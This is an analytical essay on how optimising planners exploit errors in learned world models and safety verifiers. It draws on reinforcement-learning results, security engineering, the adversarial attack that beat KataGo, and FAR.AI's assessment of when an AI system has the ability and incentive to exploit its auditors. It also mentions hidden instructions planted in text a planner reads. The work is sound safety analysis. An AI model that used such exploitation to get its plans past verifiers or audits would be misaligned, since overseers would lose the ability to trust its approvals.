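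Picking the best of N candidates can therefore raise the probability of any event by at most a factor of N. This holds for any score, even if the candidates aren't independent. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses the same factor to bound how much picking the best of N responses can magnify the errors of a learned scoring system for language models.

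So an average error rate remains usable as long as Nε is small, but strict targets require very long tests. Showing that the grid's yearly risk is below one in 10,000 already takes 30,000 years of error-free running. If the planner then picks the best of 1,000 schedules every hour, the guaranteed limit on the yearly risk rises to about 10%. Restoring the original target would require an ε a thousand times smaller and a test lasting 30 million years. The engineers would also have to measure ε on the planner's own random candidates, and measure it again if retraining changed how the planner generates them.

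### When selection does no harm

The increase by a factor of N is a worst case. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) derives the exact multiplier for each candidate. When there are no ties, a candidate that outscores a fraction u of all possible candidates becomes

N × uᴺ⁻¹

times as likely to be the chosen plan as it was to be a single random draw. With N = 1,000, the multiplier is 1,000 for the very best candidate and about 370 for one that outscores 99.9% of the others. For a candidate that outscores 99% of the others, it is only 0.04, so selection makes that candidate about 23 times less likely.

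Averaged over all ranks, the multiplier is exactly 1. If false approvals are equally common among cheap and expensive schedules, choosing the cheapest of 1,000 does not change the error rate. This might be roughly true when the errors come from a thermometer that fails at random. If false approvals are mostly expensive schedules, searching for a cheap one lowers the rate.

An error that shifts every score by the same amount is also harmless when the planner is only ranking plans, since the ranking doesn't change. A verifier, however, compares each plan with a fixed limit. If the model predicted temperatures 10 degrees too low for every line, the planner would still rank the schedules correctly, but the verifier would approve one that heats a line to 95 °C.

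### Search that uses feedback

Random search is an inefficient way to plan. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a task in which only one of ten actions is right at each step. A planner that tries 1,000 random sequences has a 63% chance of finding the right one if the task takes three steps, but only a one in ten million chance if it takes ten, even with a perfect model. The same arithmetic applies to a false approval that requires ten particular decisions, so random search is also bad at finding dangerous plans.

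Practical planners mostly use directed search, in which earlier results guide later candidates. Suppose a false approval requires 20 power stations each to be in a particular state, on or off. A random schedule has about a one in a million chance of matching all 20. But suppose each station in the right state also slightly lowers the schedule's predicted cost. A planner that switches one station at a time, keeping each change that lowers the predicted cost, will reach the false approval after evaluating at most 21 schedules. For 21 random schedules, the factor-of-N bound would limit the risk of a false approval to about 0.002%.

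The bound fails for directed search because its proof adds up N equal chances, one for each random draw, and the later candidates in a directed search are not random draws. Each improvement brings the search closer to the false approval, so a later candidate can be far more likely than a random schedule to be falsely approved. A planner that already knew about the model's fault could submit a false approval on its first attempt, when N is 1. The average error rate and the number of candidates therefore don't by themselves limit the chance of a false approval in a directed search, whether or not the planner intends any harm.

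Some directed searches are still safe. If honest plans score highest, a planner that follows the score moves toward them and may never come near a false approval. But showing that a search is safe requires knowing where the errors are and how they affect the score, and an average error rate doesn't include that information.

### "Optimization Amplifies"

In *Optimization Amplifies*, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant (2018) argued from this effect that AI safety needs the habits of mathematicians as well as those of experimental scientists.

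Garrabrant begins with the number 82,000, which consists entirely of 0s and 1s when written in base 2, 3, 4 or 5. A mathematician would say it is an open problem whether any number above 1 does the same in every base from 2 to 6. A scientist would say that no such number exists, since the odds of finding one fall exponentially with its length and a search up to 2,000 digits has found nothing. Garrabrant would trust the scientist. If he had to choose, he would rather bet the world that there is no such number than accept a 1% chance of destroying the world.

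He would take the same attitude to an asteroid or a plague, but not to AI, because optimisation can turn a very small probability into a large one. His first example uses random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single number exceeds 4 about 0.003% of the time (Garrabrant's figure of 0.006% also counts numbers below −4). The largest of 100,000 numbers exceeds 4 about 96% of the time.

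His second example is about small errors in the goal. If you choose the number furthest from 0.499 out of ten random numbers between 0 and 1, the result will usually be near 0 or near 1, and changing 0.499 to 0.501 makes little difference. With a very large set of numbers, though, the number furthest from 0.499 is almost certainly close to 1, while the number furthest from 0.501 is almost certainly close to 0. On a grid, a small error in the predicted cost of one line could similarly lead a strong planner to a completely different schedule, but it would hardly change a weak planner's schedule.

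Garrabrant concludes that scientists are good at telling a probability of 0.01% from one of 99.99%, and mathematicians are good at telling 99.99% from 100%. The mathematicians' skill rarely matters without strong optimisation, but a strong search may end up in the remaining 0.01%. The puzzle about number bases fits this too, because no search will find a number that doesn't exist. Likewise, a model with no false approvals is safe from any planner, but some planners could still exploit a model with very few.

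Garrabrant adds that any optimisation, not just an adversary's, has a drastic effect on small probabilities and errors. This seems too strong. Picking the best of ten options raises a one-in-a-million risk to at most one in 100,000, and doesn't raise it at all if the errors are unrelated to the score. He wants people to understand AI systems as thoroughly as they understand steam engines and rockets, but he doesn't demand certainty that a system will be safe, which he calls an impossibly high standard.

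### How planners exploit learned models

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where AI systems learn by trial and error, have dealt with this problem for years. Many of their systems learn a model of how the environment responds to actions, then search for actions that do well in the model. When those actions do badly in reality, researchers call it *model exploitation*. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) traces this use of "exploit" back to at least 1996. The full phrase became common after David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2018 paper on world models and a 2019 paper by Michael Janner and colleagues. Later methods keep planners away from the parts of a model that are based on little data. One, from 2020, treats any step where the model's predictions are very uncertain as a dead end.

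*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also proves that some exploitation is almost unavoidable. It calls a model exploitable if one way of acting scores better than another in the model but worse in reality. If the planner can vary its behaviour continuously, every imperfect model is exploitable, apart from trivial cases and models that happen to rank everything correctly. This is because some small change in behaviour improves the predicted result but worsens the real one. The same holds if the planner considers only behaviour close to the best possible.

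The theorem alone is not enough to show danger, because the options whose ranking is reversed may differ negligibly. The paper also limits the size of such reversals. If each step earns between 0 and 1 point, the planner looks about T steps ahead, and the model's predicted probabilities are off by at most δ for any action in any situation, then no reversal exceeds about T²δ points. With δ = 0.001, this is 0.1 points out of a possible 10 when T is 10, and 10 points out of a possible 100 when T is 100. As with the (1 − ε)ⁿ result, knowing the average error is not enough for this guarantee.

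Short planning horizons may explain why some systems show little exploitation. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, a simulated task in which a two-part pendulum must swing itself upright, and found small differences over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper suggests this was probably because the system planned only a short way ahead and replanned at every step.

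However, high average accuracy is not enough to make search safe. Chang and colleagues added search to a system called MR.Q, whose learned model was about as accurate as that of a rival system, TD-MPC2. The same search procedure improved TD-MPC2 on nearly all the tasks but made MR.Q consistently worse. On Acrobot Swingup, it lowered MR.Q's score by about 107 points. They traced the harm to a different learned component, which estimates how well things will go after the plan ends. The search chose actions that were rare in that component's training data, and its estimates for those actions were too high. As a remedy, they trained several estimators and used the lowest estimate.

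Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, compared directed search with other sources of plans for steering a simulated robot through a maze, using a fixed world model. The directed search made up to 90 small adjustments to each plan, each in the direction that most reduced the predicted distance from the goal. That direction reflects both real improvement and growth in the model's error. Over 720 starting points, the first ten adjustments reduced the real distance from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 adjustments it was 23.4, although the predicted distance had kept falling, and the gap between the two had nearly doubled.

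At each of 300 starting points, they then took eight plans from each of three sources, ran every plan in the simulator and checked whether the model had ranked them correctly. The proposals came from a separate network trained to suggest actions for a given goal.

| Source of the eight plans | Correlation between predicted and real ranking | Model picked the best plan (chance is 12.5%) | Average optimism of the predictions |
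|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded actions from the training data | 0.41 | 27% | 1.9 |
| Proposals from the separate network | 0.28 | 22% | 1.2 |
| Winners of eight directed searches | −0.03 | 12% | 17.4 |

The model ranked unoptimised plans usefully, but its rankings were useless for plans that a search had optimised against it. Some of the drop may have occurred because the eight winning plans were similar in quality and therefore hard to rank, but that wouldn't explain why the predictions became so much more optimistic.

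When a search selects a bad plan, it has often considered a good one. In a stress test on a simulated two-room task, *FlexiWorld* (2026) found that the search considered at least one successful plan in 1,775 of 1,800 trials but selected a successful plan in only 878. Part of the cause was that the planner could request movements beyond the robot's limits. The model scored these movements as requested, but the simulator reduced them to what the robot could do. About a fifth of the values in the selected commands were outside the limits.

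The clearest measurement comes from *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026), which ran each planner's current plan in a simulator after every round of search. One test used DINO-WM, a published world model, on 148 problems in which an agent must pass through a door in a wall. In each round, the planner drew 300 random action sequences, kept the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and drew the next 300 from around those. Its success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling through the first 30 rounds. By round 30, the planner was failing 52% of the problems it had solved in earlier rounds.

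Across thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, this loss ranged from 0% to 68%. It was at least 14% in seven and at most 8% in the other six, so a long search isn't always harmful. Replanning can also hide the loss. On the wall task, the standard procedure stops each search after 10 rounds and lets the agent plan again, and the agent solves 88% of the problems by its second plan.

Tian and colleagues traced the failures on the wall task to a single systematic fault. In the training images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the position labels recorded only one. The model learned both, and its average error on held-out data looked normal. The search found plans with oversized movements that ended at the goal in the model's predictions but on the wrong side of the wall in the simulator. After the researchers retrained the model on corrected labels, the planner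 lost only 5% of the problems it had solved, and its success rate rose to 82%.

Before anyone found the fault, the model's predictions gave almost no warning of it. Among problems the planner had already solved once, the predicted cost distinguished failing plans from successful ones about as well as chance. Limiting the planner to movements within the range of the training data reduced the losses from 52% to 37%. The same limit made no difference on a cube-moving task, because the failing plans there combined ordinary movements into sequences that the model mispredicted. A verifier that relied on either model would probably have approved many of the failing plans, because the model predicted that they would reach the goal.

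## Treating model errors as vulnerabilities

Computer security has long dealt with attackers who choose inputs to make a system fail, so its methods start from what an attacker would need to exploit an error.

### Murphy's computer and Satan's computer

*Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) is a classic account of the difference. It examines cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages that computers use to identify users and authorise payments. These protocols are hard to get right, even though one may have only two to five messages, because an opponent may control the network and alter the messages at will. Anderson and Needham compared this to programming a computer that gives subtly and maliciously wrong answers at the worst possible moment. Experts missed a flaw in one such protocol for 12 years, and a flaw in another, which Needham had helped to design,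 for 17.

One of their examples is a British bank that wanted its cash machines to work offline overnight. The bank wrote each customer's PIN on the card in encrypted form but didn't link the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card-encoding machine put other people's account numbers on his own card, withdrew their money with his own PIN, and taught others to do the same. Customers don't normally change the data on their cards, so a failure rate measured before the fraud would have been close to zero.

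The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, used "Murphy's computer" to mean a machine that suffers random errors. A reliable program has to survive those errors, whereas a secure one has to survive an intelligent opponent who tries to cause the worst failure at the worst time and can do so repeatedly.

Schneier (2008), in *The Security Mindset*, described the habit of thought this requires. He and a friend once opened a toy ant farm and found a card to send off for live ants. The friend was surprised that ants could come by post. Schneier noticed that the company would send live ants to anyone whose address he wrote on the card. Good engineering, he argued, involves thinking about how to make things work, while the security mindset involves thinking about how to make them fail. (An editor of the page on *security mindset* at LessWrong,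 a discussion forum, was unsure who coined the term.)

Some of his readers objected that good engineers study failure too. Another reader answered that engineers mostly study unintelligent failures, such as lightning striking a power line, while security professionals study failures that somebody causes on purpose. The same reader added that it is often better to listen to the engineer, because natural failures can be far more common than malicious ones.

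MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates the difference with numbers. A program that takes one kilobyte of input has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave, testing a billion random inputs a second would not find one before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program may be able to construct one. Yudkowsky adds that the optimisation matters more than the adversary, since any process that selects strongly for strange states can find them.

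The dialogue also distinguishes "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining attacks and blocking them, from a deeper skill of removing assumptions. An ordinary paranoid hides the password file, while a better designer stores only a scrambled version of each password. The scrambled version can confirm a correct guess but is very hard to turn back into the password, so security no longer depends on keeping the file hidden. On the grid, ordinary paranoia might mean guarding the weather station that supplies the model. The deeper approach would be to put a thermometer on the cable in the valley, so that the line's safety depends on the thermometer, which is simpler to check, instead of on the weather readings.

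The page *AI safety mindset* on Arbital, a website that explained problems in AI safety, applies this way of thinking to AI. It says the analogy is imperfect, because an AI system should not be an adversary if its designers succeed, but it calls that condition "a large 'if'".

### A threat model in place of an operational profile

A failure rate requires an operational profile, or pattern of use, and an attacker makes that pattern unstable. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) tried to apply reliability methods to security. They treated security breaches as failures, vulnerabilities as faults, and the behaviour of attackers together with normal use as the operational profile. They concluded that security never has a fixed profile, because attackers learn about the system, drop methods that no longer look promising, and invent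 attacks that neither they nor the owner had imagined. Littlewood and colleagues still used probability, since nature also produces inputs that an owner could have anticipated but didn't.

Security engineers instead use a threat model, a description of what an attacker wants, knows, can access and can spend. Researchers who attack AI systems often distinguish three degrees of access. A black-box attacker has only general knowledge of the system, a gray-box attacker can also submit inputs and see the results, and a white-box attacker has the system's full internal details. The table applies the idea to the sheltered valley, where the model's value of h is too high.

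| Attacker | Knows | Can influence | Can spend | Use of the error in the valley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vandal | That power lines can overheat | Nothing in the schedule | A few evenings | None |
| Dishonest electricity trader | Past schedules and weather forecasts | Its own offers to buy and sell power | Months of staff time | Arrange trades that load the valley line in still air |
| Insider at the company that built the model | All of the equations and data | The weather readings | Years | Search for the worst schedule, then falsify readings so that it passes |

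An attacker with enough access needs only one error. Arbital contrasts this with bridge-building, where an engineer needs one design that stands up. A security engineer needs a design that defeats every attack available to the opponent, and one that has survived every attack so far may still fail against the next.

Treating errors as vulnerabilities changes the value of fixing them. If a world model has ten equally common errors, fixing nine cuts its failure rate by 90%. But an attacker who can reach all ten will use the remaining one, so the repairs only make a usable error harder to find. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* gives the example of prisoners who work around the prison and are planning a tunnel. If the guards start watching one office block, the prisoners can dig in the next one.

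Whether an attacker can exploit an error matters as much as the error itself. If a relay physically prevents heavy current on the valley line, nobody can exploit the wrong value of h, and a security engineer may reasonably leave it in the model. A safety engineer might also use the relay, but would then calculate how often it fails, while the security engineer would ask who can switch it off.

Security engineers also repair errors that look harmless. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, treat any bug that could crash it as a security hole, even if they know of no way to exploit it, because a crash means the code doesn't work as they believed. By the same reasoning, a temperature prediction that is off by three degrees on a cool line deserves investigation.

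Treating model errors as vulnerabilities can take a lot of work. A commenter on Arbital's page objected that adopting the security mindset usually means claiming that the extra work is justified by the harm attacks would do. In AI safety, the commenter argued, effort spent on one type of failure may leave another unsolved, so someone has to show that the first deserves priority. The objection seems fair. A threat model helps answer it by ruling out attacks that no plausible attacker would have the resources to carry out.

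### Why redundancy gives less protection against an attacker

Fault trees multiply the failure probabilities of independent parts. Suppose three teams build world models of the grid, each model wrongly approves one unsafe schedule in 1,000, and their errors are independent. The probability that all three approve a random unsafe schedule is then one in a billion. But if there are a trillion possible unsafe schedules, all three models will approve about 1,000 of them, and an attacker needs to find only one. Redundancy still helps, because a blind search for such a schedule would take about a million times as long as a search for one that a single model approves.

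In practice, one trick may defeat every layer. MIRI's dialogue describes a programmer who hides seven encryption keys in seven places on a computer. An attacker who has found the first two has probably found a way to read the disk directly, so the other five add little protection. Similarly, if all three models of the grid take their wind speeds from the same weather service, an attacker who falsifies the service's data corrupts all three at once.

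Yudkowsky accepts layered defences if the main one should hold by itself, the others are there in case it fails, and the extra complexity doesn't create new weaknesses. Twenty amateur codes applied in sequence would not meet that standard, and in the dialogue an intern at the US National Security Agency breaks them in an afternoon.

### Measuring strength by effort

An insecure system can run for years without a breach if nobody attacks it, so time without a breach is weak evidence of security. Littlewood and colleagues proposed measuring the attacker's effort instead, which could combine money, time, skill and experience. An attacker can do much of the work away from the target system, for example by studying another copy of it. Measuring effort also accounts for bribes, which take no time but are more likely to work when they are larger.

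If E is the effort needed for the next breach, they define the security function as

R(e) = P(E > e)

This is the probability that the system withstands an attack of effort e. It plays the same role as the probability that a machine runs for a given time without failing.

The simplest reliability models assume that a machine still working is no more likely to fail in the next hour than in its first. An attacker's chances, however, can improve with every failed attempt. Someone guessing a four-digit PIN has a 1 in 10,000 chance on the first attempt, but a 1 in 1,000 chance after ruling out 9,000 numbers. Littlewood and colleagues note that the attacker could also sell the list of failed guesses. They also wanted to model the attacker's reward, because it determines how much effort an attack is worth.

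They called their proposal tentative and expected it to need experiments. *Towards operational measures of computer security* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995) described two experiments on measuring effort and reward. In 1997 Jonsson and Olovsson reported that attackers in an intrusion experiment went through three phases: learning, standard attacks and invention. During the standard phase, the times between breaches fitted the same distribution that reliability engineers use for random failures. That suggests failure rates may work tolerably well for familiar attacks by ordinary attackers. Failure rates would be least reliable for inventive attackers, who matter most for a system that has to withstand serious opposition.

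Cryptographers already measure a cipher's strength by the effort needed to break it. A cipher has a security level of n bits if the best known attack takes about 2ⁿ operations. At 128 bits, a machine performing a billion billion operations a second would need about ten trillion years to complete the attack. A 56-bit cipher was the American government standard from the 1970s, but in 1998 a machine costing less than $250,000 found one of its keys in under three days. The security level depends on which attacks people know as well as on the cipher itself, so it also falls whenever somebody discovers a better attack.

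In one of Arbital's examples, a programmer proves that a program replies only "Yep" to the right password and "Nope" to any other. If the password has 20 characters and each could be any of 64 symbols, there are 2¹²⁰ possibilities, which gives 120 bits of security. The proof is valid, but its model of the program leaves out time. The program compares the characters in order and stops at the first wrong one, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that starts correctly. An attacker who can time the replies can find the characters one by one, in at most 20 × 64 = 1,280 guesses. Even if the attacker needed a million guesses to average out network delays, the password would provide only about 20 bits of security instead of 120.

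A reader of Garrabrant's *Optimization Amplifies* wrote that, roughly speaking, the security mindset is about the difference between a probability of 99.99% and one of 1 − 10⁻¹⁶, whereas mathematics is about the difference between 1 − 10⁻¹⁶ and 1. In this view, security is closer to science than to mathematics. Hardly anything useful has a proof of security, and most of the rest depends on physics and economics.

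If an attacker guesses blindly, these probabilities can be converted into the time needed to find an error. At a billion guesses a second, an attacker would on average find an error with probability one in 10,000 in about ten microseconds, and one with probability one in 10¹⁶ in about four months. Even 10⁻¹⁶ is weak by cryptographic standards, since it corresponds to only 53 bits. If the attacker gets feedback, as in the password example, a tiny probability may give no protection.

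### Rowhammer

Engineers had measured the natural error rate of computer memory before anyone showed that people could use software to cause errors deliberately. A memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks, so the chip has to renew it many times a second. Programs and most proofs about them rely on a simple model of this hardware, in which a bit keeps its value until something writes to it.

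Engineers knew the model was slightly wrong, because cosmic rays and electrical faults sometimes flip a bit. A 2009 study of Google's servers found that about 8% of memory modules had at least one error in a year. The usual remedy, error-correcting memory, works well against random flips. It stores extra bits alongside each word of data, which typically let it repair one flipped bit and detect two. Three independent flips in one word would be extremely rare.

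In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that a program could flip bits in parts of memory it never wrote to. Memory cells sit in rows, and opening one row repeatedly can make some cells in neighbouring rows lose charge before the chip renews it. The effect appeared in 110 of the 129 modules they tested, and in some, about 139,000 accesses to one row were enough. Ordinary programs rarely open the same row that often, because the processor keeps frequently used data in a separate cache. The following year, researchers at Google gave an ordinary program full control of a computer by using the effect, now called Rowhammer, to corrupt the records of which memory the program was allowed to use.

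Error-correcting memory made the attack harder but didn't stop it. Researchers at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam found that the memory takes measurably longer to return a word when it corrects an error. An attacker can use that delay to find weak bits one at a time, without causing damage, and then flip three bits in the same word at once, which the memory may not detect. A fault tree would underestimate this risk because it would multiply three small probabilities, when the attacker has made all three flips likely.

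Manufacturers then built defences against Rowhammer into the memory chips. Researchers got past them in 13 of 42 modules in 2020, and in all 40 modules of another set in 2021. In 2025 a team from ETH Zurich and Google got past the defences in all 15 newer-generation modules it tested from one manufacturer. An engineer who knew only how often cosmic rays flip bits could not have predicted these attacks.

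### The attack on KataGo

A learned model can also have errors of this kind, even if its average performance is excellent. The program KataGo plays the board game Go better than any human. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research organisation FAR.AI reported training an opponent specifically to beat KataGo. The opponent won 97% of its games against a superhuman version, although it was trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

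The opponent is a poor Go player that human amateurs can beat, but it defeats KataGo by steering the game into positions that KataGo misjudges. In the best-known version of the attack, KataGo builds a large ring of stones and does not detect the threat to the ring until it is too late to save it. Strong players seldom create such positions, so KataGo's record against them revealed little of this weakness. Letting KataGo search further ahead made the attack harder, but FAR.AI could still beat KataGo when the program examined up to ten million positions per move.

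The same attack also worked against two other Go programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, so a committee of these programs might have given less protection than their individual records suggested. In early 2023 an amateur player, Kellin Pelrine, learned the method and used it, without a computer's help, to win 14 of 15 games against a top program. The method had taken a lot of computation to find but took very little to use.

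In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. One trained KataGo on hand-made examples of the dangerous positions, another trained it against a succession of new attackers, and the third used a different type of neural network. Some stopped the original attack, but none withstood an opponent newly trained against it. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring. The defences forced attackers to train again but did not remove the underlying weakness.

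Researchers in image recognition can sometimes prove that no change to an image below a certain size will alter the program's answer. FAR.AI cites a 2022 method, DensePure, that classified 84% of unaltered images correctly. It could guarantee a correct answer for about 78% of images against extremely small changes, but for only 55% against changes up to three times as large, which are still too small for a person to see. The guarantee depends on how much the attacker can change the image, just as Littlewood and colleagues' R(e) depends on how much effort the attacker makes.

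### The dispute over terrorism risk

Terrorism experts have argued about whether to give an attacker's choices fixed probabilities. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk of biological attacks with an event tree, which followed an attack from the terrorists' choice of pathogen and target through to the casualties. Experts supplied a probability for each branch. In 2008 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, recommended that the department stop using the assessment in that form. One main criticism was that terrorists observe the country's defences and choose their attacks accordingly, so the probabilities should come from a model of an intelligent adversary.

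Suppose experts believe that attackers have a 90% chance of choosing substation A and a 10% chance of choosing substation B, and that an attack would cost £100 million at A or £80 million at B. The expected loss from an attack is £98 million. If the operator makes A impregnable, the expected loss calculated with the same probabilities falls to £8 million. But attackers who notice the new defences will go to B instead, and the loss will be £80 million.

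Louis Anthony Cox also criticised the formula that multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence, in a 2008 article. He objected that it ignores correlations between the three. If attackers are active on 10% of nights and a substation is unguarded on 10% of nights, multiplying the two implies that they will find it unguarded on 1% of nights. But attackers who wait for the guard to leave will find it unguarded every night they are active, which is 10% of nights. Cox also argued that the three numbers are ambiguous and subjective, and that ranking targets by their product doesn't show how best to divide a budget among the targets.

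Barry Ezell and colleagues defended probabilistic methods in 2010. They argued that a probability can express the defender's uncertainty about what an attacker will do, even if the attacker decides deliberately. Models of the attacker's decisions can help supply those probabilities, but they need assumptions about the attacker's aims and knowledge, which are also uncertain. Ezell and his colleagues did not expect any single method to be enough and saw a continuing role for event trees.

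Gerald Brown and Cox replied in 2011 that such estimates can mislead even when the experts are unbiased and perfectly calibrated, because attackers may act on information the experts lack. Suppose a power station has ten doors and exactly one is unlocked, but the experts don't know which. They correctly give each door a 10% chance of being unlocked, and may conclude that an attack through any one of them would succeed 10% of the time. But an attacker who has tried the doors will choose the unlocked one and succeed every time. Brown and Cox recommended defences that hold up across a range of possible attacker beliefs. Littlewood and colleagues had already pointed out in 1993 that a system's owner and its attacker would assign different probabilities to the same event.

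The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Ezell and colleagues could accept a probability that depends on the defences and on what attackers know, and Brown and Cox object mainly to probabilities that ignore those things. Fixed rates can also work when there are many attackers and their methods change slowly. A reader of *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Yudkowsky's second dialogue on the subject, argued that many firms sensibly treat fraud as a small yearly loss, because a hundredfold increase is unlikely. That reasoning holds only if no single fraud would be ruinous, so it would not suit a grid where one successful attack could black out a region.

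### What carries over to a planner

The objection to fixed probabilities applies even if the planner is not trying to cause harm. When engineers correct the value of h for the valley, a planner that minimises cost will move the load elsewhere, possibly to a line where the model has another hidden error. So the engineers cannot estimate the benefit of the correction by assuming that the planner will keep submitting the same schedules, just as the operator in the example cannot assume that attackers will keep choosing substation A.

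Cox's point about correlation also applies here, since a planner may load the valley line heavily just when the air is still. Brown and Cox's point about information applies too, so a per-plan bound has to hold even after we learn which plan the planner chose.

Arguments that depend on a human attacker's motives are less useful. Terrorists and criminals may give up if the reward is too small or the punishment too severe, but a cost-minimising planner would not stop for either reason. It also does not aim for the worst disaster. Satan's computer fails at the most damaging moment, whereas the planner's errors will occur wherever they lower a schedule's estimated cost. A defence that assumes the most harmful plan may therefore be more cautious than this planner requires.

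The idea of attacker effort applies to a planner only with changes. A human attacker may need days to try another idea, while a planner can evaluate thousands of schedules in that time for very little money. But the grid's operators control the planner's computing budget and its access to the verifier, and a bank has no such control over a criminal. They can also run a copy of the planner many times on simulated weather and count how often it finds known errors, whereas terrorism analysts have few attacks to learn from. Ezell and colleagues' defence of probability is therefore stronger for a planner than for terrorists, provided that the planner in service searches the same way the copy did in the test.

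## Whether the planner should count as an attacker

A planner that only minimises cost will use an error in the world model whenever it makes a low-cost schedule look safe. An attacker would also study the model for errors and learn from each rejected plan. How closely a planner resembles an attacker depends on whether it gains from false approvals, what information it has about the model, how often it can submit plans, and whether outsiders can influence it.

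### Ability and incentive

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* looks at methods in which one AI system, the helper, trains or checks another, the main system. It rates how much ability and incentive the main system would have to exploit the helper's errors. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements.

| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
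|---|---|---|---|
| Training on rewards predicted by a helper | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating recorded behaviour | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation, then repeated improvement by consulting copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Tools that only audit a system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

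In the first two methods, training rewards whatever the helper rates highly, so it pushes the main system towards options the helper overrates. An imitator gains nothing from a helper's mistakes, because its training only rewards matching the recordings. A system that consults copies of itself has unusually good information about their weaknesses, but it needs good answers from them, so it has an incentive to avoid questions they would answer badly.

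The case in the last row looks most like a verifier. FAR.AI rates ability as low there because the audited system knows only part of how the audit works and can't learn by trial and error. The incentive is higher than it might seem, since developers may stop or adjust a training run after a bad audit. The systems that remain are then the ones that passed, much as repeatedly adjusting a model to do well on a test fits the model to that test.

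Guaranteed safe AI weakens both of the protections in that row. A planner can try again after a refusal, so trial and error is part of the design. It may also have to supply the proof or certificate that its plan is safe, which requires the world model's equations and so gives it white-box access. Publishing the value of h has a similar effect, because others can read it besides the engineers who can dispute it. Secrecy would not help much, because, as FAR.AI points out, human researchers have often attacked systems they knew only in general terms.

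However, a planner can know the model without knowing its errors. The heating equation doesn't show that one valley is sheltered. To target that error, a planner would also need a map or some old temperature readings, and would have to notice that they disagree with the model. Without such information, a planner can still end up at the error through selection, but it can't aim for it. The most worrying planner is therefore one that knows more about the world than the people who built the model.

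The planner's incentive depends mainly on what the developers reward. If they train it by rewarding each approved schedule, it belongs in the first row of the table. If they reward low costs and penalise high temperatures measured on the real lines, an overheated line counts against the planner, at least where there is a sensor.

Outsiders can supply an incentive the planner lacks, as the dishonest trader does by arranging trades that load the valley line in still air. If the planner reads outside text, such as market notices, someone could also hide instructions in that text. Engineers may therefore need to take the same precautions with a planner whose aims are harmless as they would against an attacker.

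How easily the world model can be fooled also matters. FAR.AI's best guess was that a moderately resourced adversary could exploit any current machine learning system that does a non-trivial task. In 2023 its researchers put the chance of solving this problem before AI transforms society at 20%, of solving it only afterwards at 45%, and of never solving it at 35%. This concern applies directly to a world model that is a trained black-box simulator, and less directly to equations that engineers have audited, which can be wrong but usually have fewer places where an error could go unnoticed.

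### Will a powerful planner find every error?

Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gives the strongest reason to treat every powerful planner as an attacker. He expects that as AI systems grow more powerful, they will become likely to find and exploit every weakness in safety or security. He concludes that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, and that any approach that works against powerful AI must use formal proof. His argument applies even if the planner isn't malicious. One error can be enough to make a system unsafe, and engineers may not know in advance which planner will have a reason to exploit it.

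But the same argument applies to the world model. If a powerful planner finds every weakness, it will find the wrong value of h, and a proof that relies on h won't stop it. Omohundro proposes stating what the adversary can do and building systems whose safety depends on fewer facts. A proof about the software is enough if the adversary can reach the machine only through its intended digital channels. If it can tamper with the machine physically, engineers need a model of the device and a proof that covers a stated class of attacks.

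His treatment of DNA synthesis machines shows how far this can go. He proposes that a biosafety board draw up a list of safe sequences and that the machine refuse to make anything else, so software wouldn't have to work out which sequences are dangerous. A planner can't find a false approval on that list unless the board made a mistake. The equivalent for the grid would be a list of schedules that operators had already run safely in similar weather. This would be much safer, but it would give up most of the benefit of a planner, which is finding good schedules nobody has thought of.

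Omohundro's "every" is probably too strong as a prediction. A planner may lack the facts that would reveal an error, or a relay may keep it from using one. The word is more reasonable as a design assumption, because engineers often can't tell which errors a planner will miss.

### When an adversary comes into existence

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher who has criticised Yudkowsky's use of the security mindset, objects that the laws governing how AI systems learn are not adversaries. Training makes small changes to a system to improve its score, and involves no opponent who studies the engineers and waits for them to relax. Pope accepts that a misaligned AI system, one whose aims conflict with its developers' aims, would be "thinking back", so the security mindset would then be appropriate. But he sees preventing such a system as a research problem on which people have made enormous progress.

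He gives most of the credit to pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large body of text before it learns any particular task. He cites research on RoBERTa, a language model that, with enough pretraining, stopped relying on superficial shortcuts in its later training examples and learned the linguistic rules behind them. Similarly, a planner with good background knowledge might learn from its examples to keep lines cool, while a cruder system would learn a loophole.

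One critic replied that training is neutral but is still a search for a program that scores well. Whether that program is an adversary depends on the scoring method and data that people choose. If most choices lead to a misaligned system, developers need the security mindset before training starts. Pope and this critic agree that training doesn't try to trick anyone, but they disagree about how many ways of training produce a system that does. An analogy with computer security can't settle that disagreement.

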